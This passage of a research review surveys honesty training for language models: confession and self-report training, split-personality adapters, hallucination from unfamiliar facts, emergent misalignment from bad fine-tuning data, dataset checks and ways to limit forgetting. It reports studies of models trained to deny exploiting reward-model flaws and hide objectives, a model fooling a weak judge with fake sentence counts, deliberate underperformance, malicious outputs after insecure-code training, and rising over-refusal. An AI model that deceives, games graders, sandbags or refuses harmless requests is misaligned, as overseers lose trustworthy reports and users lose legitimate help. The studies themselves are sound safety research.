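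To measure the cost, Chaurasia and colleagues took questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. They put these to the models trained on free-form answers and to one trained with the original recipe:

| Model | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Supplied errors | 48% |
| Original recipe | 43% |
| Own errors | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 before training | 9%, or "essentially 0%" |

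The post gives both error rates for the untrained model, the lower one in its summary and 9% in its results. They may differ because the questions were selected from those GPT-4.1 had answered correctly once, but it got 9% of them wrong when asked again. The difference matters most for the model trained on its own errors, which lost 2 points of accuracy measured against the 9% rate and 11 measured against the lower one. For the other two models, the loss is large either way.

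The 43% error rate on SimpleQA also casts doubt on a conclusion in *Spilling the Beans*, which took the unchanged benchmark scores as a sign that false answering had not spread far beyond the training data. SimpleQA is a different dataset from the one that supplied the 385 school-level questions, yet its error rate was slightly higher than the 39% on questions of the original kind.

Training on the model's own errors therefore solved most of the accuracy problem but also removed most of the benefit. In the first test of transfer, the system prompt told the model to argue for a given answer and hide any mistake, and the researchers then asked whether the answer was true. They subtracted the confession rate for correct answers from the rate for wrong ones. The difference was 48 points for the model trained on supplied errors but only 5 for the one trained on its own, no better than the untrained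 model. With no system prompt, all three models confessed reliably. With a milder prompt that told the model only to defend its answer, the two trained models still confessed reliably, but the untrained one did not.

The gap was wider on two of the original hidden-objective tasks. The model trained on supplied errors scored almost perfectly on detection, while the one trained on its own errors scored far lower. A third model, trained on all ten sampled answers to each question, right and wrong, also did much worse than the model trained on supplied errors, despite having about four to five times as many examples.

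### Two explanations that failed

Chaurasia and colleagues tested whether the problem was that GPT-4.1 believes its own mistakes. If it does, training it to tell users that those answers were false would teach it to contradict itself rather than to confess. They built two more sets from the model's own errors, matched for difficulty. One used wrong answers that the model gave only occasionally, with an average belief of 0.13 on their measure, and the other used its most strongly held mistakes, with an average of 0.65. The two resulting models had nearly the same detection scores, although the first set should have transferred better if belief were the problem.

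Both models rejected 89% of wrong answers that came from elsewhere. This suggests that the model trained on its own errors had not just learned to disown whatever it would have said itself, since it would then have accepted those answers. It rejected 47% of its own wrong answers, compared with 27% for the other model, so it was more willing to admit its own factual mistakes. Yet it was less honest in the tasks that mattered.

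The researchers hypothesise that what transfers is the habit of giving reports that match the model's beliefs, as shown by its behaviour. This fits the experiment on very difficult questions, where admissions had to match belief to have much effect. It fits less well with the finding that a fivefold difference in belief changed almost nothing. However, the model sometimes gives even the weakly held wrong answers, but it never gives the supplied ones. It's unclear from these data whether what matters is the complete absence of belief or the fact that someone else chose the answer.

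The pattern could also arise because training made the model less obedient, and neither test rules this out. In the first transfer test, the model trained on supplied errors did much better than the model trained on its own errors only when the system prompt told the models to hide their mistakes. Running the 247 conflicts on both new models would show whether the model that confesses more also ignores its instructions more often.

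All of these results come from one model, GPT-4.1, and largely from one random seed. The belief experiment was small and used a single test. Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4.1's internal states, so they can't check directly what it represents as true. Still, Li and Tan also worked on the original method, and their reporting a failure to improve it makes the follow-up more credible.

Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the original recipe is suitable only for auditing. *Spilling the Beans* tested that use by having the ordinary GPT-4.1 carry out the tasks and then questioning the fine-tuned copy about the transcripts, as if the actions were its own. With this setup, users would get their answers from the ordinary model, which was not trained to make mistakes. However, detection fell from 0.98 to 0.90, and the fine-tuned copy revealed significantly fewer details on one of the four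 tasks.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

In the GPT-4.1 experiments, the versions that transferred best had also learned to answer falsely. This trade-off may be avoidable, since the researchers tried only a few ways of producing the false answers. In the most promising alternative, a system prompt asks for the false answer and training covers only the admission. The prompt then explains the false answer, and no part of the loss rewards the model for answering falsely unprompted. This version recovered some of the transfer. *Spilling the Beans* doesn't report its accuracy, though the 4-point drop from training on admissions alone suggests that any loss of accuracy would be modest.

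A more thorough solution is to keep the honest report in separate weights. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, train a LoRA adapter that stays off while the model answers. The developer then switches it on, and the model reviews its answer and marks it as a pass or a fail. Like a separate confidence estimator, the adapter can't make the answer worse, because it plays no part in producing it. The training set that worked best for Casademunt and colleagues was adapted from the data used to train this adapter.

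The test used a Llama 3.3 70B model trained to exploit invented flaws in reward models and to deny doing so, much like the altered Haiku model in Anthropic's experiments. Before the adapter was added, the model admitted to none of the responses that exploited a flaw. With the adapter, it flagged 96.6% of them and correctly passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B that read the same responses flagged only 46.1% of those that exploited a flaw, so the adapted model was probably using information unavailable to an outside reader.

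Dietz and colleagues also compared training responses from the altered model with responses from the ordinary Llama it was based on. Overall accuracy was 96.0% with both. This doesn't contradict the follow-up study, because the two models were closely related and a prompt had usually encouraged the bad behaviour in both sets of responses. The researchers also tried to keep only examples in which the model knew it was misbehaving, a requirement that most honest factual errors would not meet.

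These results are for the best of two to four review prompts, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. Across all the models they studied, they generated 28,321 examples on 11 topics, well above the limit for a small dataset. The method adds a review but doesn't make the answer more honest, so a developer still has to decide what to do when the review contradicts a reply that a user is about to read.

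### Rewarding the report separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" on request after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainty. The same weights produce the answer and the confession, but reinforcement learning uses one reward for the quality of the answer and another only for the honesty of the confession. Admitting to a shortcut earns the second reward without reducing the first.

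This resembles training on the admission alone, since the honesty reward applies only to the report. But here the model writes its own answers during training, so it confesses to things it has really done. OpenAI tested the model on kinds of task that were absent from the training and designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Because that is a share of all cases, the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. If it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

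Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect a model to confess honestly even if it can fool the judge. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes 10% of the time, while a trick that deceives the grader works 50% of the time, so the trick earns more reward. Denying the trick in the confession might also work half the time, but admitting it is easy to do and easy to verify. As long as an honest confession convinces the judge more than half the time, it earns more reward than a denial.

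They tested this by using a weak model to judge both outputs. The task required each sentence to be a certain length, and the judge was poor at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length, and this increasingly fooled the judge. Meanwhile, the confessions improved until the model admitted nearly every failure.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer training run. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because the untrained model seldom confessed to things it hadn't done. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to say that it had failed an instruction, whereas the untrained model had often only expressed doubt. Confessions seemed to get worse only on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but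 not that it did so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

Self-report training of any kind probably can't teach a model to admit mistakes it hasn't noticed. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to such mistakes or to ambiguous instructions. A model can report a shortcut it knows it took, but not a wrong date it believes is right. This may be why GPT-4.1's own factual errors made such poor training material. For mistakes the model doesn't notice, calibrated confidence is a better training target.

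The effect on the answers is less clear than the effect on honesty. OpenAI trained a control model in the same way but without confessions, which is the right comparison, but its post includes no scores for either model on the main task. Because the rewards are separate, the model gets no extra reward for changing an answer to suit its confession. The answers could still change because training on the confessions changes the weights that also produce the answers. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept with relatively little computation and data, but it still required reinforcement learning on a frontier model, a much larger undertaking than fine-tuning on 770 examples.

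## Checking the examples for unfamiliar facts and dishonest answers

Self-report training deliberately includes false answers, but other honesty datasets can contain harmful examples by accident. For instance, a correct answer about something the model hasn't learned trains it to make claims it has no basis for. Developers therefore have to check each example against both the facts and what the model has already learned.

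### Why a correct answer can be a bad example

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the harm from such examples in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, in ten prompts with different worked examples. They collected 170 answers per question, taking the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. If none of the answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown, as they did for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 questions with correct answers, varying the share of unknown facts while keeping the number of questions fixed.

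The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best score on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm. But with longer training, the score of a version trained only on unknown facts fell from 95.6% at that point to 55.8% after 50 passes, measured on the test questions the original model had known best.

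The loss was roughly proportional to the number of unknown facts learned. Let k and u be the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as shares of the whole dataset. Test accuracy, in percent, was then about

36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

If half the facts in a dataset are unknown to the model, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4 points. With one such dataset, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data, though the penalty was 3.0 instead of 8.3. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to give answers it had no grounds for.

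In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation for how models form such habits. If a model has no information about the subject of a question, the question doesn't help it predict the target, but it can still lower its average loss by learning how often each response occurs among the unfamiliar examples. They suggest that it then answers new unfamiliar questions according to those frequencies.

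They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. The right answers to the familiar training questions were spread evenly across A, B, C and D, while those to the unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the trained model came to splitting its probability evenly between B and C, whatever the right answer.

In another test, researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar TriviaQA questions with "I don't know", and the trained model used the phrase more often as the test questions became less familiar. A control model was trained on equally many "I don't know" answers, but for questions chosen without regard to familiarity. How often it declined to answer did not depend on how familiar the question was.

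Unfamiliar facts affect every kind of honesty data, even if the developer isn't trying to teach the model to abstain. A sycophancy dataset with 50 firm answers about things the model has never learned also teaches it to answer firmly when it doesn't know.

### How far the finding holds

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model had known fell by about 15 points from its peak. Training on the known facts alone did not cause this drop.

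However, they found evidence for a different explanation, that new facts interfere with similar ones the model already stores. They trained a model to place invented towns in real countries. When the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), learning a million of them lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points. With random codes as names, the loss was at most 4 points. They argue that the names shouldn't matter if the model were simply learning to guess.

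This is good evidence about why models lose facts, but weaker evidence that they don't learn to guess. A model could learn to guess about random codes and still answer normally about Milan. The test also covers only questions the model could answer at the start, whereas Kang and colleagues studied questions that models couldn't answer. Both effects could occur, but forgetting where Milan is would make a model less accurate, while confidently naming a country as a guess would make it less honest.

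Ordinary instruction data reduced factual accuracy less. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 2.6 points lower than before training and 7.4 points lower than the most accurate run.

Many honesty examples contain several claims, and *Stick to What You Know* describes a way to check each one. A second model splits the response into claims and writes five questions about each, and the base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. Across 3,468 instruction examples, 79.4% of the factual claims counted as known for Qwen3-4B-Base.

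The researchers then trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals, and varied which factual claims they kept. The middle columns of the table show the share of claims that outside evidence supported, excluding refusals.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Supported claims: general subjects | Supported claims: biographies | Biographies declined (of 500) |
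|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 |

The half-filtered data worked no better than data in which every factual claim was unknown, so partial filtering may help little. However, the versions also differed in the number of claims per response, and the experiment used only one model. Part of the improvement in the top row comes from the model declining to write about obscure people.

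All three versions were trained on the same number of refusals, but only one refused often. This fits Kang and colleagues' account that when ordinary responses contain no claims unfamiliar to the model, refusals are the model's main examples of what to do when it lacks knowledge.

The full method, which rewrites responses to remove unknown claims, lowered the average score on four general benchmarks by 0.9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. It also made the model refuse too often: it declined 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, most of them for creative writing. Training instead on unchecked responses from the base model lowered the share of supported claims on general subjects from 76.6% to 73.0%.

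### When 1% of the answers are bad

Training a model on wrong answers can do harm well beyond the subject of those answers. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (October 2025) tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3-32B on correct, subtly wrong and severely wrong versions of datasets on code, mathematics and medicine, each with about 5,000 to 10,000 examples. It measured honesty with three parts of MASK, and also tested the two smaller models on DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning.

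In an additional test on financial advice, Llama's honesty score on the part of MASK that gives facts in the prompt was 49.3% after training on correct answers, 21.2% after subtly wrong ones and 15.0% after severely wrong ones. Training Qwen2.5 on severely wrong medical advice instead of correct advice lowered its score on the same part of MASK from 74.5% to 32.5%, but raised its score on requests for disinformation from 85.6% to 98.4%. That increase doesn't necessarily mean the model became more honest, because evasive answers can also raise MASK scores.

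The researchers also mixed bad medical advice into 10,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. The smallest share that lowered honesty was 1%, or about 100 examples. They report that this caused relative drops in Qwen2.5's score of 25% from the untrained model and more than 30% from a control trained on Alpaca alone. The table gives the scores for Llama.

| Training data | Facts in the prompt | Disinformation | Statistics |
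|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 48.0% | 70.8% |
| Alpaca only (control) | 62.8% | 42.4% | 29.2% |
| With 1% bad advice | 50.4% | 28.8% | 29.2% |
| With 2% bad advice | 43.1% | 28.0% | 18.8% |
| With 10% bad advice | 39.4% | 39.2% | 17.7% |

The version with 1% bad advice scored higher than the untrained model on facts in the prompt, but 12.4 points lower than the control. The 8% decline for Llama given in the paper's text matches neither comparison. On statistics, ordinary Alpaca training alone lowered the score by over 40 points, and the first 1% of bad advice did not lower it further. The 1% figure is therefore a good reason for caution, but not a threshold that holds for every model and test.

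Results on DeceptionBench were less consistent. Llama was deceptive in 25.7% of cases after control training, 21.1% after training with 5% bad advice, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. For Qwen2.5, 2% bad advice raised the rate from 18.9% to 22.8%, or about seven more of the benchmark's 180 scenarios.

The bad advice had little effect on general ability. With 5% bad advice, both models scored exactly the same as their controls on school mathematics. A developer who tests only for capability loss would miss this kind of damage.

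### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

These experiments build on a 2025 discovery by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious responses to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses the term only for a real change in behaviour, not for a loss of ability, which can look similar.

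Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* with bad advice on eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to spot when checking data by eye.

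Estimates of how much bad data it takes to harm a model vary widely. In the OpenAI experiments, 25% was enough for health advice, while code took 75%. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), also on GPT-4o, reports a dramatic drop in performance and safety at 10%. These figures depend on the judge and scoring threshold, and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) argues that dividing examples into good and bad overlooks differences in how much each example contributes. A score of zero doesn't prove that a model is safe, because an internal feature linked to misalignment became more active with only 5% bad data, before any misaligned answers appeared.

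The researchers call this feature a "toxic persona" because it activates on text by morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features with similar effects in four open-weight models. Models seem to learn such characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can make a model act like one of them.

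Good examples can also reverse the change. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took the GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. That is 140 examples, but the paper gives the total as 120, and as 200 in its summary table. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced the score to 0.5%, but that model was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

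This supports the idea that a small dataset can have broad effects when it encourages behaviour the model already has. But GPT-4o was well behaved before it was trained on the insecure code, so the good examples restored an earlier state, much as 60 steps restored the habit of admitting ignorance in Shi and colleagues' experiment. They don't show that 120 examples can make a model more honest than it has ever been. On a broader test, some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original level after 180 steps, so the restoration was also incomplete.

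The main test used 44 prompts to check for malicious, illegal or unethical answers, so it provides no evidence about calibration or sycophancy. Secure code and health advice both worked without mentioning honesty, so a developer who repairs a damaged model with honesty data needs a control to show that the honesty content mattered.

### An honesty file full of dishonest answers

Even careful researchers can end up with the wrong labels. When Anthropic's researchers published the honesty data from their tests on five kinds of dishonesty, they linked the wrong file for the Goals examples, one in which every response was dishonest. Helena Casademunt, whose team used the data in its work on censored models, noticed the mistake. The researchers corrected the link and said they did not believe their own experiments had used the wrong file.

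Anyone who trained on that file would have taught the model to lie, and might have concluded that honesty training makes models less honest. The problem wasn't apparent from the file's name, but reading almost any example would have revealed it. Most errors affect only a small part of a dataset, so finding them takes more work.

### Checking a dataset in order

A developer can check an honesty dataset in four steps:

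1. Test each question on the model before training.
2. Remove or relabel examples that contain unfamiliar facts.
3. Read a random sample of the complete examples.
4. Balance the labels.

Testing the questions is much like sorting them for abstention training, but it applies to every dataset that contains facts. Ten answers per question is a reasonable start. Gekhman and colleagues found that with fewer than ten prompts, the unknown group included more questions that the model could later answer. For longer responses, the developer has to test each claim separately.

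How to handle an unfamiliar fact depends on the purpose of the example. A developer can remove the fact from sycophancy data, replace the answer with "I don't know" in abstention data, and keep the model's own answer with a low confidence in confidence data. Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the unknown half of a dataset with "I don't know". The model then got 61.8% of the questions it chose to answer right, both at the best stopping point and after 50 passes. But at the best stopping point it answered only 58.7% of questions, so it got 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% without relabelling. Its wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to 22%.

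The filter should keep facts the model answers correctly only some of the time, as well as those it answers most reliably. Training on facts where the model's most probable answer was right for some prompts but wrong for others gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts where it was right for every prompt.

The developer should read the sample after relabelling, because that step can introduce errors of its own. If a share f of the examples is bad, the chance that n random examples include at least one is

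1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the examples are bad and 300 are read, the chance of finding at least one bad example is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 0.1% are bad, the chance falls to 26%. Finding no bad examples in a sample of 300 therefore suggests that no more than about 1% of the data are bad. In a dataset of 10,000, that could still mean 100 bad examples, as many as lowered honesty in the Alpaca experiment. Ruling out a share of 0.5% with the same confidence requires a clean sample of about 600.

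The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every bad example. If they catch only 80%, the chance of finding one among 300 drops from 95% to 91%, and they need to read about 373 to bring it back to 95%. They should have the correct answers and the model's test results beside them, since a subtly wrong answer or an unfamiliar fact can look fine. With 1,000 short examples, it may be easier to read them all, which takes a little over eight hours at 30 seconds each.

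A bad example is worth tracing to its cause. Three bad examples in a sample of 300 suggest about 100 in a dataset of 10,000, so correcting only those three would leave about 97 in place. If the three share a prompt template or came from the same batch, the developer can search for others like them, fix those too and then draw a new sample.

Balancing comes last because filtering changes the proportions. Suppose a dataset has 500 true-or-false questions whose answer is "true" and 500 whose answer is "false", and the model knows 450 of the first group but only 250 of the second. After filtering, 64% of the answers are "true", and a model could do fairly well by always answering "true". Dropping 200 of the "true" examples at random restores the balance.

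Answers that are balanced overall can still be unbalanced within a group of questions. The multiple-choice results from Kang and colleagues suggest checking the balance separately among the less familiar questions, where the model is most likely to copy the most common answer. Refusals should also appear across subjects and formats, and the users in the examples should be right as often as they are wrong. Any new examples the developer writes to fill gaps need the same checks.

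## Choosing training settings that limit capability loss

A dataset can pass all of these checks and still make the model worse at unrelated tasks. A language model uses overlapping sets of weights for honesty and arithmetic, so an update that makes "I don't know" more likely on trivia questions also slightly changes how the model solves equations. If the examples contain no equations, getting worse at them doesn't raise the loss, so training doesn't correct the decline. Researchers call this forgetting, and it may be why some models scored lower on MT-Bench after self-other overlap training.

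Training settings affect how much a model forgets, but much of the evidence comes from training on mathematics, code and science rather than honesty.

### Measuring how far the model has moved

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much training has changed a model's responses. For a prompt x, an original model π₀ and a trained model π, it is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · ln[π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

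where the sum covers every possible response y. Suppose the original model answers "Gimli" 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time. If training changes these shares to 80% and 20%, the KL divergence is 0.04. If training swaps them, so that the model says "I don't know" 90% of the time, it is 1.76. Real models have too many possible responses to add up, so developers estimate the sum. They sample responses from the original model and average the difference between the log probabilities that the two models give them.

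In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that this KL divergence, measured on prompts from the new task, predicts forgetting. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. The KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a much smaller model that classified images of digits, it explained 96%. The size of the weight changes in that model explained 34–58%, depending on how they measured size.

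A developer can therefore estimate the risk of forgetting from the training prompts alone. The estimate is useful for comparing runs, but capability tests are still necessary because it leaves over a quarter of the variation in the language models' forgetting unexplained. Honesty training has to change some answers, so the lowest KL divergence isn't the goal. If two runs produce the same gain in honesty, the one with the lower KL divergence has probably lost less capability.

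### How long and how fast to train

More passes through the data and a higher learning rate both let the weights move further. In experiments on code and mathematics, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that forgetting tends to worsen as training continues. In two results described earlier, which are closer to honesty training, longer training made unfamiliar facts more harmful and undid part of the fall in sycophancy on questions of opinion.

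The easiest precaution is to save a copy of the model several times during each pass through the training data and measure each copy's honesty, capability and KL divergence. The developer can then choose the earliest copy that reaches the honesty target. The final test needs to use new questions, because choosing a copy from several by its score inflates that score.

### LoRA or full fine-tuning

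LoRA can change each weight matrix in only a limited number of directions, which leaves less room to disturb other abilities. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* reports that after instruction training on code, models scored 0.509 on tests of earlier abilities with LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After instruction training on mathematics, the scores were almost equal (0.567 and 0.559). Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well, so the advantage doesn't come only from learning less.

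A high learning rate can reverse this advantage. When Shuttleworth and colleagues tested a range of learning rates on RoBERTa, a small language model, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning at the highest rates. A developer who switches from one method to the other should therefore retune the learning rate.

Two recent variants of LoRA are designed to reduce forgetting further. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to earlier abilities. With the penalty, models kept about 4 percentage points more of their performance on those abilities than with ordinary LoRA. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting more but made the model learn less, or more slowly. *Least but not Last* (2026) instead chooses which components of the weight matrices to train. None of these results come from honesty training.

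LoRA also lets the developer weaken the adapter after training by multiplying its output by a number below 1. If a model becomes more honest but fails a capability test, the developer can halve the adapter's effect and test again in a few minutes, without further training.

### Holding the old behaviour in place

Mixing ordinary examples into the training data should help the model keep its old behaviour, because getting worse at those examples raises the loss. Wei and colleagues added one part ordinary data to five parts sycophancy data. In self-report training, an equal mixture did not weaken the effect of the training. Neither experiment shows how much capability the ordinary data preserved.

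The source of the ordinary responses also matters. The control fine-tunes in earlier sections showed that ordinary instruction data can lower a model's scores even without any honesty data. Responses written by the model itself are safer because they match how it already responds.

A KL penalty is a more direct way to keep the old behaviour. It adds a term to the loss:

L = −ln π(y | x) + β · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

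The developer computes the second term, a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, on ordinary prompts, because on honesty prompts it would hold back some of the intended change. β sets the penalty's strength. An ordinary training example contains one acceptable response, while the penalty compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. This requires running the original model during training as well, but with LoRA, the developer can switch the adapter off instead of loading a second copy.

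Kapoor and colleagues greatly reduced calibration error with such a penalty, one of the clearest results in honesty training. This shows a gain in honesty but isn't evidence that the model forgot less.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also tested KL terms in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 design ways to make Qwen3.5-2B less sycophantic, and limited the methods the agents could use. For each limit, the table shows the percentage of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the best method closed. The overall score is a geometric mean over three benchmarks, so a method can't score well by improving only one.

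| Methods allowed | Overall | Feedback on users' work | Personal advice (ELEPHANT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on public data | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| SFT on any data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| SFT on any data, with a KL term | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

The agents could use the KL term as a penalty on ordinary prompts or to teach the new behaviour. In the second case, they trained the model so that its probabilities when the user gives an opinion matched the original model's when the user doesn't. The improvement may therefore come from better teaching rather than less forgetting. Each row also comes from a single search on one small model. Even so, plain SFT barely changed the model's personal advice, whatever the training data, which supports the earlier concern that training on true-or-false claims doesn't affect this kind of sycophancy.

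### Training on the model's own responses

Training on fixed responses from another source can move a model far from its starting point, even if it could have given equally good answers in its own words. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the smallest change that makes every response acceptable is to keep the model's own acceptable responses, in their original proportions, and drop the rest. If a share s of its responses is already acceptable, the KL divergence of this change is −ln s, which is 0.69 for a model that responds acceptably half the time and 4.6 for one that does so 1% of the time. This is the divergence in the other direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), which predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment.

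To create honesty data, developers can sample several responses from the model for each prompt and keep an honest one, writing a response themselves only if none is honest. Instructing the model to be honest makes honest responses more common, but they may differ from what the model would write without the instruction.

Reinforcement learning goes further by drawing new responses from the current model throughout training. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, models trained this way improved on the new task with almost no loss on other benchmarks, without a KL penalty. SFT produced similar gains but substantial losses, especially in mathematics.

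A further experiment with the chemistry questions tested which part of reinforcement learning reduced forgetting. It compared four methods, two that trained on fresh responses from the model and two that trained on fixed ones. Within each pair, one method also learned from wrong answers. The model forgot less with both methods that used fresh responses, and learning from wrong answers made little difference. The simpler of these two methods samples responses, keeps the correct ones and trains on them as SFT would. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit by alternating short rounds of sampling, filtering and SFT.

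The evidence from honesty training is mixed. Damani and colleagues' calibration reward improved accuracy on other tasks, while starting with a short round of SFT reduced it in their mathematics experiment. But in the self-report experiments, using the model's own errors removed most of the benefit and most of the damage. On-policy data limit how much a model changes, which is a disadvantage if the honest behaviour is very different from its current behaviour.

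### The order of refusal training

Developers often want a model to refuse both questions it can't answer and harmful requests. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that the order in which a model is trained on these two kinds of refusal affects how much general ability it keeps. They used CRaFT to teach three models to abstain, and FalseReject to teach them to refuse harmful requests. FalseReject also aims to prevent needless refusals of harmless requests. The researchers trained all the weights for three passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.000002. The table gives percentage scores on MMLU and then on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

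| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 / 65.5 | 69.0 / 62.6 | 71.2 / 47.6 |
| Abstention only | 65.5 / 42.3 | 70.8 / 37.5 | 65.2 / 45.2 |
| Safety only | 57.4 / 50.3 | 67.5 / 71.1 | 56.7 / 50.9 |
| Abstention, then safety | 61.8 / 66.6 | 70.5 / 70.1 | 69.6 / 51.8 |
| Safety, then abstention | 46.6 / 35.3 | 61.5 / 60.2 | 60.3 / 45.3 |
| Both sets shuffled together | 55.4 / 52.3 | 64.3 / 61.6 | 62.5 / 46.3 |

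Training for abstention first and safety second preserved nearly all of the MMLU and GSM8K scores, while the opposite order lowered both scores in every model. Llama dropped the most, losing 16 points on MMLU and 30 on GSM8K. Training for abstention first also made abstention unusually selective. On TriviaQA, Gemma's wrong answers fell from 19.6% to 8.8%, while its correct answers fell only from 68.2% to 67.5%.

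Over-refusal changed even more. On harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, abstention training alone raised Llama's refusal rate from 26.4% to 59.6%. Adding safety training afterwards reduced it to 15.2%, but doing safety training first and abstention training second raised it to 74.8%. Released chat models have usually had safety training already, so adding abstention data to one could cause a similar increase, which a test with only factual questions would not detect.

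Son and colleagues suggest that starting with safety training makes a model less likely to respond in general, before it learns to abstain only when it doesn't know the answer. Their analysis of the models' internal states gives this some support. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised abstentions with 80–86% accuracy, while one trained on abstentions reached only 58–63% on safety refusals. These results show an uneven overlap between the two behaviours, but they don't show that the overlap is why the order of training matters.

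The mathematics scores also call for some caution. Either kind of training alone lowered Llama's score by at least 15 points, yet the two in sequence left it slightly above where it started. Abstention training probably changed how the model responded, for example by making it decline or leave out its working, and safety training then reversed this. Safety training is unlikely to have restored a mathematical ability that had been destroyed. Son and colleagues also used these benchmarks to choose the best order, which slightly favours the order they chose. The result is a good reason to try both orders, but it does not yet establish a general rule.

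### Recipes found by automated researchers

Chen and colleagues gave their agents ten problems. One was sycophancy, and three others also concern honesty as this report uses the term, or come close. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received its scores and tried again. They couldn't use responses from a stronger model or any benchmark data. The table shows how much of the gap to a perfect score the best method closed.

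| Problem | Model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting its own beliefs under pressure | Gemma 2 2B | 82% |
| Making claims a source doesn't support | Llama 3.2 3B | 40% |
| Hiding uncertainty | Olmo 3 7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5 2B | 26% |

On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

The method for the first problem combines several of the choices above. It uses 2,000 to 2,600 examples, and Gemma wrote almost all the target text itself. The agents trained a LoRA adapter for one pass at a learning rate of 0.00005, 25 times the rate Son and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. Many of the examples put the model under pressure to change an answer, and the target is the answer it gave without pressure. Others ask the model to continue a text that contains a false statement, and the target corrects the statement. Matching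 examples contain a true statement instead, so the model can't succeed by contradicting everything it reads. The agents also added ordinary requests and examples in which the model follows harmless formatting instructions.

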